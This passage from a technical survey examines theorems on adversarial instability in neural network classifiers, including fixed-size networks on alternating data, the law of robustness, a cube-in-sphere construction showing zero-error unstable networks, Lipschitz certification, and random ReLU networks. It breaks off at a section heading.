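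The second statement must also cover every other network of the same dimensions. Subtracting $\delta$ from the second coordinate of each label-1 point puts all the points on one straight line. The true labels don't change, and they still alternate along the line, but now only the first coordinate can be used to tell them apart.

Along a line, a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at most once. A layer of $N_1$ units therefore divides the line into at most $N_1+1$ intervals, and on each interval the layer's output is a straight-line function of position. Some interval must contain at least a fraction $1/(N_1+1)$ of the points. The same argument applies to the second layer on that interval, and to each later hidden layer on the interval chosen before it. After the last hidden layer, at least $1/[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)]$ of the points remain, in a consecutive run on which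 the network's output is a straight-line function of position. That output crosses the threshold at most once, so the network's label changes at most once along the run. Since the true labels alternate, the network gets about half of the run wrong.

If the network labelled the original data correctly, all these errors are at label-1 points, because the label-0 points have not moved. The same change, subtracting $\delta$ from the second coordinate, therefore makes the network misclassify all of them. For inaccurate networks, the proof sorts the errors by label and keeps the larger group. It also adds a very small shift along the line, and varying that shift gives uncountably many perturbations instead of one.

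This works only if the sample contains enough alternations between labels. Points $2j-1$ and $2j$ are equally likely, with a combined probability of about $0.38\,j^{-3/2}$. The first pair takes 38 per cent of the draws and the second 14 per cent, but the probabilities fall slowly enough that larger samples keep adding new points. A sample of size $n$ very probably contains at least $0.16\,n^{2/3}$ distinct points, and at least a fifth of the neighbouring pairs among them have different labels. The exponent 3/2 in the theorem comes from this $n^{2/3}$ growth.

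For the third statement, a network with one wide hidden layer uses only the first coordinate. Four ReLU units make a flat-topped bump that equals 1 around a single label-1 point and 0 around its neighbours, and the network sums one such bump per label-1 point. The attack fails because the network's output does not depend on the second coordinate. But the network's width must grow with the sample size, which is why Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that a stable network needs "variable dimensions".

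### What adversarial training can still do

Adversarial training replaces each training example with its worst perturbed version and chooses the network that minimises the resulting error. It still chooses among networks of one architecture, and the second statement covers all of them, so Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that adversarial training cannot solve the problem. The same reasoning applies to any other training method or cost function, and to adding more data, since a larger sample is only further past the threshold. They add that adversarial training "will reduce the performance if it increases the stability".

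That last claim goes further than the theorem. The theorem guarantees errors near $q$ points, and for a fixed architecture the largest permitted $q$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, so its share of the sample shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. The unstable points may also be ones the distribution rarely produces.

A network of fixed size can do well on these data. About 99 per cent of the probability lies on the first 11,700 points or so. A network can use one bump for each label-1 point among them, which takes about 23,400 hidden units. Two more units can add the second coordinate divided by $\delta$ for the remaining points, with a steep term in the first coordinate switching that contribution off elsewhere. This network labels every point of the distribution correctly, and the attack on the second coordinate works on only 1 per cent of the data. A network of the same dimensions that relies wholly on the second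 coordinate is equally accurate but unstable at every point. Moving from the second network to the first therefore increases stability without reducing accuracy. However, adversarial training cannot achieve stability at every data point for every sample size here.

The theorem therefore makes instability universal among networks of a given size, but it does not make it typical among inputs.

### How large a sample the theorem needs

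For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and $q = 100$ unstable points, adding one to each width and multiplying gives $101^3 = 1{,}030{,}301$. The second term of the maximum is therefore $(1.03 \times 10^8)^{3/2}$, or about $10^{12}$. With a failure probability of 1 per cent, the first term is only $10^6$, so the sample must contain at least $10^{12}\,C$ examples.

The theorem does not specify $C$, but its proof imposes three conditions on it, and the strictest requires a value of about 4 million. The theorem then requires about $4 \times 10^{18}$ examples. Only the $\mathrm{p}^{-3}$ term needs so large a constant. If each term had its own constant, about 9,500 would be enough for the term that contains the network's size, but that term would still require $10^{16}$ examples. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, is large enough to satisfy the stated condition only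 for a network with a single hidden unit and $q = 1$. Even then, the guarantee holds with a probability of about one third.

The separation between data points is just as unrealistic. The theorem guarantees separation only on the scale of $(Cn)^{-4}$, where $n$ is the larger of $r$ and $s$, divided by $\mathrm{p}$. The fourth power arises because $n$ draws typically reach points as far down the line as $k \approx n^2$, where neighbours are only about $1/k^2$ apart. For the network above, with the sample split evenly between training and validation, the guaranteed scale is about $10^{-108}$. The stable network in the proof is correspondingly huge, with more than $10^{47}$ hidden units, although one built only for the points drawn could be far smaller.

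This construction cannot occur in digital images. A pixel with 256 brightness levels allows at most 255 changes of label along its axis, and one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units can follow all of them. Deeper networks can follow even more changes, because the number of straight pieces can multiply with every layer. Engineers also tend to enlarge their networks as their datasets grow, which is the remedy the theorem allows.

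So the theorem does not explain why a particular image classifier is unstable. The mechanism behind the instability applies more widely. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić point out that the successful network learns a feature that correlates well with the label but is itself unstable, and they cite experiments on image classifiers that found such features. A network can do this at any sample size, but below the threshold the theorem does not imply that it must, since stable networks of the same dimensions may fit the data as well.

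### Networks of unrestricted size

If network size is unlimited, stable networks exist for essentially every classification problem. Liu and Hansen (2025) prove this in two forms in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* They first needed a measure of stability other than the Lipschitz constant, which is infinite for any classifier that switches labels on a connected domain. By that measure, a function with a single step is as unstable as the Dirichlet function, which takes one value on the rational numbers and another on the irrationals.

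Their measure is class stability, in the form of the margin integrated over the domain:

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \int_{\mathcal{M}} \inf\{\|x-z\| : f(z) \ne f(x)\}\,dx.$$

Points outside the domain $\mathcal{M}$ count as having a separate label. (von Berg and colleagues' version averages over the data distribution instead of volume.) On the interval from 0 to 1, a step at 1/2 has class stability 0.125. The alternating labelling from the fixed-size theorem, which switches at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, has class stability 0.072. The infinitely many switches reduce class stability by less than half because nearly all of them lie in a short interval near zero.

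The first theorem states that, on any bounded closed region, some network agrees with the true labelling $f$ at every input more than $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary of $f$. The network can have a single hidden layer of sufficient width, or width $d+m+2$ and sufficient depth, where $m$ is the number of classes. For 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, that width is 3,084. If an input has margin $h > \epsilon$ under $f$, every point within $h - \epsilon$ of it is more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, so the network gives all those points the same label. For each input well inside the region, the margin under the network is therefore at most $\epsilon$ smaller than the margin under $f$.

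The second theorem applies to any measurable labelling $f$ on a bounded closed domain and uses a version of class stability that ignores sets of zero volume. For any finite set of data points with positive margins, there is a network that labels them all correctly, differs from $f$ only on a set of arbitrarily small volume, and has class stability at most $\epsilon$ below that of $f$.

Neither theorem bounds the size of the network, so both are consistent with the fixed-size theorem. For the alternating labelling, a network can ignore the stretch near zero because that stretch has almost no volume. If the network must also classify data points in that stretch correctly, it needs more units as the points move closer to zero. Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can compute the networks they prove to exist. A second theorem in the paper by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić gives a related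 case in which no algorithm can do so reliably.

### The law of robustness

The alternating line was designed so that small networks would fail on it. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) works out how many parameters a stable fit requires for more natural data. The result applies to real-valued functions and measures stability by the Lipschitz constant. It settled most of an earlier conjecture about networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian data.

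They make three assumptions. The function depends smoothly on $P$ parameters of moderate size. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. And the labels contain noise, so that even the best prediction from $x$ has an average squared error $\sigma^2 > 0$. A distribution in $d$ dimensions satisfies isoperimetry with constant $c$ if, for every function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t \ge 0$,

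$$\Pr\big(|g(x)-\mathbb{E}\,g| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

The sphere, the cube and the Gaussian distribution qualify here too. The law then says that, with high probability over a sample of $n$ examples, every function in the class with a training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A function with about as many parameters as examples must be steep somewhere, with a slope of order $\sqrt{d}$. Bringing the slope down to order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

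To see the idea of the proof, suppose the labels are random, each $+1$ or $-1$, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry its values cluster around their mean, so it cannot be near $+1$ on a sizeable share of inputs and near $-1$ on another. At least one of these shares is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that the function fits all $n$ examples is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $P$ parameters behaves like a finite collection of about $e^P$ functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most $e^{P-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/P$.

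No better law is possible at the upper end. Random points on a sphere are far apart, so one can fit every label by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each point and adding the bumps up. The resulting function has a slope of order 1, and storing it takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, because each of the $n$ bumps has a centre with $d$ coordinates and a height.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around 3 million. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the law's prediction of $nd$ parameters comes to 47 million. They argued that the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, perhaps 15 to 150, which lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly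 trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative, since the experiments limited the size of changes in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and measured accuracy on new images, whereas the law uses the $\ell_2$ norm and training error.

The law has two limits that bear on how common instability is. First, it applies only to functions that fit the noise, so it doesn't cover networks whose training stops before that point. Second, it bounds only the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the law allows functions that are steep only where inputs hardly ever fall.

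The requirement is weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, for general distributions, a number of parameters of order $n$ may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises the corresponding lower bound on the Lipschitz constant as of order $n^{1/d}$ for any distribution with bounded support. With 50,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 224 in two dimensions but only about 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, which is effectively no constraint.

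### The law for classifiers

von Berg and colleagues carry the law over to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average margin, their form of class stability. Their main version covers a finite set of classifiers and takes $P$ to be the logarithm of their number, with $P \ge n$. This is less restrictive than it sounds. A network whose parameters are 32-bit numbers belongs to a finite set, and the logarithm of that set's size is at most 22 times the number of parameters.

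Let $R^*$ be the lowest true error rate of any classifier in the set, and suppose that $R^* \ge \epsilon$. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every classifier with a training error of at most $R^* - \epsilon$ has class stability below

$$\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{cP}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\epsilon}}\right\},$$

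where $K$ is an absolute constant. The first term carries the scaling $\sqrt{P/(nd)}$. With $P \approx n$ it is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it reaches order 1 only when $P \approx nd$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 coordinates, $nd$ is about $1.5 \times 10^8$.

The proof uses the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive where the classifier answers $+1$ and negative where it answers $-1$. Moving an input by some length changes this distance by at most that length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 even though the label jumps at the boundary. Isoperimetry then limits how well classifiers with large average margins can fit random labels. This limit keeps their training errors close to their true errors, which are at least $R^*$. A classifier whose training error is well below $R^*$ must therefore have a small average margin.

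This answers the objection that steep places might be rare, since a few inputs alone cannot make an average margin small. But the assumptions leave less room for large margins than the formula suggests. If $c = 1$, $d = 3{,}072$ and a classifier gives each label to at least 10 per cent of inputs, its signed distance concentrates around its mean and often takes both signs. The mean can therefore be at most 0.044 in size, and the average margin at most about 0.09. This ceiling follows from the same concentration argument as before, holds for any number of parameters, and is of the same order as the law's bound at $P = n$. On a single isoperimetric cloud of data, only a classifier that gives nearly every input the same label can have a large average margin.

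Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of several such clouds, where the law is more informative. When the clouds lie far apart and each contains a single class except for a few wrong labels, a classifier can fit the wrong labels by drawing a small island around each of those examples. New inputs seldom fall near an island, so the average margin stays large, but locating each island takes about $d$ parameters. A network with only about one parameter per example has too few parameters to do this, so its boundary has to run close to most inputs.

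The condition on $R^*$ excludes problems that some classifier in the set solves perfectly, such as the alternating line. It can also exclude easy datasets. At 95 per cent confidence, the sample-size condition requires $\epsilon$ to exceed 2.2 per cent when $n = 60{,}000$. Gilmer and colleagues' MNIST network had an error rate of only 0.7 per cent, so the law as stated does not apply to a set of classifiers that contains it. A companion result for infinite families of networks bounds only the average confidence of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, a ratio that can be small even when the average margin is large.

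### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

von Berg and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, along with some convolutional networks, until they labelled at least 99 per cent of the training data correctly. They estimated each input's margin by the smallest successful attack. An attack can overstate a margin by missing a shorter route to the boundary. Where no attack succeeded within radius 2, they recorded 2, which can understate it.

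On CIFAR-10, the average margin rose with width and then levelled off for both kinds of network. Test accuracy did the same, though it stayed near 50 per cent for the fully connected networks. The widest eight-layer network has about 36 million parameters, a quarter of $nd$, so these experiments never reached the size the law would require for full stability. On MNIST, the average margin also rose with width for networks with a step function in place of the ReLU.

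The one exception was among eight-layer networks on MNIST, where the average margin at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues traced this to training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99 per cent, while the widest needed two. Margins continue to grow after the labels are right, so the extra passes increased the narrow networks' margins. When every network trained for seven passes, the margin rose with width throughout. It also rose at sufficiently large widths when they extended the range to 16,384. The exception is consistent with the law, which sets only an upper limit, and shows that networks of similar size and accuracy can differ in stability because of how long they trained.

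A test on synthetic Gaussian data with 784 coordinates examined the isoperimetry assumption. With a small variance, the average margin rose with width and then levelled off, as it did on the image data. With larger variances, which weaken concentration, the margin rose and fell irregularly and declined for the widest networks. More parameters therefore do not guarantee stability. Under the law, size is necessary for stability, but von Berg and colleagues leave open whether it is ever sufficient for classifiers.

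### Two senses of "too small"

The fixed-size theorem and the law of robustness both conclude that a small network must be unstable, but they define "too small" differently. In the fixed-size theorem, a network is too small when the true labels alternate along a line more often than the network's output can change direction. That limit depends on the product of the layer widths, which grows exponentially with depth. The theorem assumes exact labels, and the failure may affect only a few rare inputs. In the law of robustness, a network is too small when it has too few parameters to record the positions of noisy examples, and the result is a smaller average margin.

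The two standards differ widely for a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. On CIFAR-10, such a network has about 330,000 parameters, more than six for each of the 50,000 training images. It is about 470 times too small by the law's standard, but far too large for the fixed-size theorem to apply, since the theorem would need some $4 \times 10^{18}$ training examples.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study a third standard that requires neither label noise nor isoperimetry. They ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any $N$ labelled points in $d$ dimensions and keep each label constant within a given radius. The answer depends on $\rho$, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. For $\rho$ up to $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$, about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough for a stable fit, and any fit needs about that many.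 With CIFAR-10's values of $N$ and $d$, however, $\rho$ must be below $7 \times 10^{-8}$ for this result to apply.

Larger radii require more parameters. For some datasets, the first hidden layer must have at least $\rho^2\min(N-1, d)$ units. At $\rho = 1/2$ and CIFAR-10's dimensions, that is 768 units, with about 2.4 million weights in total. The best general construction uses about $Nd^2\rho^4$ parameters, or 30 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The law's figure of $1.5 \times 10^8$ lies between these two numbers, but Kim and colleagues consider the worst arrangement of points, and a real dataset may need far fewer parameters.

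| | Fixed-size theorem | Law for classifiers | Robust fit of any $N$ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Alternating labels on a line, no noise | Isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels | Worst arrangement of $N$ points |
| Measure of size | Product of layer widths plus one | Number of parameters | Parameters and first-layer width |
| Size needed for stability | Grows with the sample without limit | At least order $nd$ | From about $\sqrt{N}$ to at most about $Nd^2\rho^4$ |
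| What fails below that size | At least $q$ data points, under one shared change | The average margin | At least one training point |

All three results allow both stable and unstable networks of the same size to fit the same data, provided that size is large enough. Above that size, the number of parameters does not determine whether the learned network is stable.

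## The case that zero error cannot tell stable networks from unstable ones

When stable and unstable networks of the same size both fit the data, size cannot distinguish them. Bastounis and colleagues prove that error on the sample, the usual guide, can also fail to distinguish them. For certain data distributions, two networks of the same architecture make no errors on any sample, yet one is stable at every data point and the other is unstable at nearly half of them. They call this result, their Theorem 1, "Inevitability, typicality and undetectability of instability", though "inevitability" overstates what they prove.

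### A cube inside a sphere

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, as a square inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. The four corners are the inputs with label 1. The inputs with label 0 also lie on the circle, near the middle of the four arcs between the corners.

In $n$ dimensions the circle becomes a sphere and the square becomes a cube with $2^n$ vertices. Every coordinate of a vertex is $1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$, so each vertex lies on the unit sphere. The vertices share half the probability equally. The other half belongs to label 0 and lies on the part of the sphere where at least one coordinate has absolute value greater than $(1+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{n}$, for some positive $\varepsilon$ below $\sqrt{n}-1$. The distribution may spread this half over the region in any way, or put it all at one point, so the family of distributions is uncountable.

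For $n = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the vertices have coordinates of $\pm 0.316$, and every label-0 input has at least one coordinate with absolute value above 0.632. The class separation is therefore at least 0.316. With $\varepsilon$ near its upper limit in 3,072 dimensions, the separation is close to 0.98 on a sphere with a diameter of only 2. This separation does not depend on the sample size, unlike the tiny separation in the fixed-size theorem.

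A network can separate these classes with a range check, answering 1 when every coordinate lies between $-c$ and $c$. It needs two ReLU units per coordinate, one for each limit, and computes the score

$$s(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max\big(0,\kappa(x_i-c)\big)+\max\big(0,\kappa(-x_i-c)\big)\Big],$$

where $\kappa$ is any positive number. The score is exactly zero inside the cube with limit $c$ and negative outside it. Since the threshold gives label 1 whenever $s \ge 0$, the decision boundary is the surface of that cube. Any architecture with at least $2n$ units in its first hidden layer can carry out this check, because later layers can pass the score along and spare units can have zero weights.

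Every limit from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/\sqrt{n}$ gives zero error on every sample. The unstable network in the proof uses the smallest of these limits, so its boundary runs through the vertices. The stable network uses the midpoint, $(1+\varepsilon/2)/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the two networks compare as follows.

| | Unstable network | Stable network |
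|---|---|---|
| Limit $c$ | 0.316 | 0.474 |
| Hidden weights | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Hidden biases | −0.316 | −0.474 |
| Errors on any sample | None | None |
| Margin of label-1 inputs | 0 | 0.158 |
| Margin of label-0 inputs | At least 0.316 | At least 0.158 |

As with the two thresholds on the interval, the average margin does not always show the difference between the two networks. It is 0.342 for both if all the label-0 inputs are at the point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$.

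### Why almost every small step flips the label

Part (i) of the theorem concerns the unstable network. A short step from a vertex in a random direction stays inside the cube only if every coordinate moves inward, with those at 0.316 falling and those at −0.316 rising. All $2^n$ patterns of rising and falling are equally likely, and only one of them keeps the input inside. So however short the step, the label flips with probability $1 - 1/2^n$, which is 75 per cent in two dimensions and 99.9 per cent in ten.

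Random steps almost never flipped the label on the line of data, where the boundary was flat and a small distance from each input. If a flat boundary ran exactly through an input, half of all steps would cross it. At a vertex of the cube, ten flat faces meet, and a step keeps the label only if it crosses none of them. Even with the faces 0.001 further out, random steps drawn from a ball of radius 0.158 still flip the label about 99.9 per cent of the time.

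A step shorter than 0.158 is less than half the class separation, so the nearest possible data point is still a vertex with label 1, and the altered input hasn't joined the other class in any natural sense. The distribution never produces the altered input, so the mistake never appears as an error on a sample.

The same geometry makes almost any small step a universal perturbation. A given step fails only at the single vertex where it moves every coordinate inward, so in ten dimensions it flips the label at 1,023 of the 1,024 vertices. The theorem guarantees only that a random step works on $m$ unstable sample points at once with probability at least $1 - m/2^n$. For 450 points in ten dimensions, that is only 56 per cent, although a step that fails misses just one vertex. In 30 dimensions, the chance of missing any of the 450 points is about four in ten million.

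How much of the sample is unstable depends only on how many examples have label 1, and each example has that label with probability one half. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. For a sample of $M$ examples and any $q$ between 0 and 1/2, it gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{at least } (\tfrac12-q)M \text{ examples have label } 1\big) \;\ge\; 1-e^{-2q^2M},$$

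with $(\tfrac12-q)M$ rounded down if necessary. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.05$, the exponential term is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 per cent. At least 450 of the 1,000 examples are therefore unstable with a probability above 99 per cent. To raise the guaranteed share from 45 to 49 per cent at the same confidence takes about 23,000 examples.

The proof also works when the vertices hold a share of the probability other than one half. If they held 90 per cent, about 90 per cent of the sample would be unstable. The guaranteed share of unstable points is much larger than in the fixed-size theorem, where it shrank as the sample grew.

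### The same weights and almost the same biases

Part (ii) of the theorem states that the stable network has the same architecture, also makes no errors, and gives each data point the same label as every input less than $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{n})$ away from it. This holds for every input the distribution can produce, including those outside the sample. The architecture therefore does not cause the instability, and a larger network would not remove it.

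The two networks have the same weights, but their hidden biases differ by $\kappa\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.158 for $\kappa = 1$ and 0.000158 for $\kappa = 0.001$. Any positive $\kappa$ gives the same labels, because it scales the score without changing its sign. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stable and unstable networks can be arbitrarily close together or arbitrarily far apart in the space of weights and biases.

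This closeness is less alarming than it sounds, because shrinking $\kappa$ only expresses the position of the boundary in smaller numbers. Whatever the value of $\kappa$, the faces of the two cubes stay 0.158 apart and each bias of the stable network is 50 per cent larger than its counterpart. The closeness does show, however, that distance between parameters is a poor guide to differences in stability.

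Weight regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the training objective, does not solve the problem. Shrinking the parameters of either network can bring this penalty arbitrarily close to zero. For a fixed $\kappa$, a penalty that includes the biases is even slightly lower for the unstable network, because its cube and biases are smaller.

### When a small Lipschitz constant helps

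A limit on the Lipschitz constant of the score fails for the same reason. The score is steepest when all the coordinates are out of range at once, which makes the constant $\kappa\sqrt{n}$, so a small enough $\kappa$ satisfies any limit. Bastounis and colleagues add that small Lipschitz constants can make the problem worse, because they bring the stable and unstable networks closer together. They attribute the instability to the threshold, which has to turn even the most gradual score into a sudden change of label.

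Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that the same rescaling brings any network's constant down to 1 without moving its boundary. They also trained a network whose constant could not exceed 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. It reached 99.96 per cent accuracy, so this limit alone hardly restricts which boundaries a network can learn.

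Limiting the Lipschitz constant becomes useful when training also pushes the scores to be large. If the constant is at most 1 and the score at an input is $m$ or more in size, no change shorter than $m$ can bring the score to zero, so the input's margin is at least $m$. This $m$ is a certificate, a radius within which the label provably cannot change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if training ignores the size of the scores, a network with constant 1 gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.

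One remedy is the hinge loss, which equals $\max(0, m-s)$ for examples with label 1 and $\max(0, m+s)$ for examples with label 0. For a network with Lipschitz constant at most 1, zero hinge loss implies that every training example has a margin of at least $m$.

On the cube with $n = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, setting $\kappa = 0.316$ gives both networks a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both have a score of exactly zero at every vertex, so with $m = 0.05$ the hinge loss is 0.05 on each label-1 example and zero on each label-0 example, which does not separate the two networks. But raising the unstable network's output bias from 0 to 0.05 makes its score 0.05 at every vertex and at most −0.05 at every label-0 input. Its hinge loss falls to zero, and every input now has a margin of at least 0.05. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot reach zero hinge loss if it is unstable at some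 training example at a radius below 0.05.

This shows how much the theorem depends on applying the loss to the thresholded output. The theorem covers every loss that equals zero exactly when the output matches the label, but because the thresholded output is always 0 or 1, the loss can reflect only whether a label is right or wrong. Gradient descent cannot minimise such a loss directly, because the output of a threshold is flat almost everywhere. Training methods therefore use losses on the score, which can differ between networks that make equally few errors.

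A loss on the score still needs control of the Lipschitz constant, since otherwise training can raise the scores just by scaling up the weights. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network scored the correct class 10.2 above the runner-up, but that lead vanished within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this kind of network to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz models. Small Lipschitz constants fail in the cube construction because nothing in that construction rewards a large score.

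### What one unstable minimiser proves

Empirical risk minimisation allows any network that attains the smallest error on the sample. A guarantee for this method must therefore hold for all such minimisers, and one bad minimiser refutes it. Part (i) proves that a bad minimiser exists, but not that any training algorithm would find it or that most minimisers resemble it.

Extending the example slightly shows how much the second claim would depend on the details. Let each of the 20 faces have its own limit, anywhere between 0.316 and 0.632. All these networks make no errors. If we draw the limits uniformly, the chance that any face touches a vertex exactly is zero, so the network in the proof is an extreme case. At radius 0.001, only about 3 per cent of the label-1 inputs are unstable on average. At radius 0.158, 99.9 per cent are, because a vertex is stable there only if all ten of its nearby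 faces have limits in the outer half of the range. So even within this simple family, the claim that most zero-error networks are unstable is false at radius 0.001 and true at radius 0.158, and a different distribution of limits would change the figures.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe the theorem as showing that, for some tasks, instability is to be expected in accurate classifiers. All six were among the eight authors who proved the theorem. The proof establishes that such tasks exist, but showing that instability is "expected" in them would require a further argument about which networks training produces.

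Bastounis and colleagues can answer that their main point does not require one. A loss that counts only errors is the same for the stable and unstable networks, and they conclude that methods relying on such a loss could be "structurally incapable of distinguishing between stable and unstable solutions". They are right in that setting. Both networks have zero error on the entire distribution, so neither more training data nor a check on validation data can distinguish them.

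The tie is an extreme case of what *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) calls model multiplicity, in which models perform similarly, though usually not identically, on the chosen measures but differ on another. Here their performance is identical, and they differ in how far the data lie from the boundary.

The sample does contain the information needed to choose between the networks. The distance from the label-1 examples to the boundary is 0 for one network and 0.158 for the other. For a range check, anyone can read this distance off the weights and biases, but for ReLU networks in general it is much harder to find. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether any change within a given radius flips the label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

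The difficulty of computing stable networks comes from a separate result. The cube theorem contains no lower bound on computing time, and its proof constructs the stable network explicitly. The abstract nevertheless describes computing and verifying stable, accurate networks for these tasks as "extremely challenging, if at all possible". *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that certifying accuracy and robustness is challenging, if it is possible at all. The theorem supports the narrower claim that counting errors cannot certify stability, however many examples one counts.

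### The stable network on other data

Part (iii)(a) of the theorem turns the construction against the stable network itself. Keep that network, with its limit of 0.474, and move the label-1 inputs out to the vertices of its larger cube. It still labels everything correctly, and the classes are still at least 0.158 apart. But its boundary now runs through every label-1 input, and almost every small step flips the label, as before. The same can be done with uncountably many distributions. (A further part of the theorem deals with unstable inputs that are too rare to appear in the sample.)

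Stability therefore depends on both the network and the distribution. Bastounis and colleagues compare this with the "no free lunch" principle, although their statement fixes a network, not a learning method, and then chooses a distribution on which that network is unstable. A learner that chooses its network after seeing the data can do better, because on the new distribution a limit of 0.553 restores a margin of about 0.079 on every input. So part (iii)(a) rules out a single network that is stable for all distributions, but not a method that finds a suitable network for each.

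Bastounis and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a candidate for such a method. Under the fixed-size theorem, there was no stable network for such training to find, but here one exists with the same architecture. The training has to ensure that the label stays the same throughout a ball around each example, and they warn that the computation this requires can be overwhelming in high dimensions.

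For the cube, the first stage of that search takes little computation. In ten dimensions, one random step from a label-1 example exposes the unstable network 99.9 per cent of the time, so even training with random noise would push the boundary off the vertices. The search takes more computation once there is a margin, because random noise then seldom reaches the boundary in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues therefore consider it necessary to train against deliberately chosen perturbations. Such training can only approximate the worst perturbation, as Brau and colleagues note, so a network that passes it has not been proved stable.

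## The case that random weights and gradient training favour unstable networks

The cube construction proves that an unstable network can have zero error, but not that anyone would get that network in practice. Other theorems cover networks that do arise in practice, including networks with random weights, such as those at the start of training, and networks that gradient descent reaches. For both kinds, mathematicians have proved instability on data that other networks could classify stably.

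### Why a random network is nearly linear

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, fix any non-zero input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and draw the weights of a ReLU network independently from a Gaussian distribution, with each layer much narrower than the one before it. They prove that, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, some change of length about $|x|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the label. Following the gradient of the score finds such a change. Because $x$ can be any non-zero input, the same is true of most inputs from any data distribution. The instability here comes from the network and occurs even on data that some other classifier handles stably, unlike in the concentration theorems, where it comes from the data and affects every classifier.

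The length $|x|/\sqrt{d}$ already appears for a linear score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a random vector of length 1. If the input is scaled so that $|x| = \sqrt{d}$, its coordinates are about 1 in size. The component of $x$ along $w$ is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of $x$, so the score is also about 1 in size. Moving the input by 1 along $w$ changes the score by 1, so the decision boundary is typically about 1 away from the input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d = 3{,}072$ and the input's length is 55.4, so the distance is 1.8 per cent of that length.

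In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove that a random ReLU network is almost linear over the distances covered by adversarial perturbations. Their network has one hidden layer of $k$ units. Unit $\ell$ applies the activation $\psi$ to $w_\ell \cdot x$, where $w_\ell$ is a random vector of length about 1. The score is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by a sign $a_\ell$ that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, both the score and its gradient are of order 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. One step of constant length along the gradient therefore changes the score's sign.

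With ReLU units, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. Each unit's input is about 1 in size, and a change of length 1 to the network's input in a given direction alters it by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, such a change switches about 0.6 per cent of the units. In the linear approximation, the distance to the boundary is below 0.67 for half of all draws of the weights and below 2 for 95 per cent. The proof must control every direction at once, which requires the number of units to be subexponential in $d$. Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLU networks a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ would also work. This direction is the same for every input, so it gives a universal perturbation.

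### Deeper and convolutional networks

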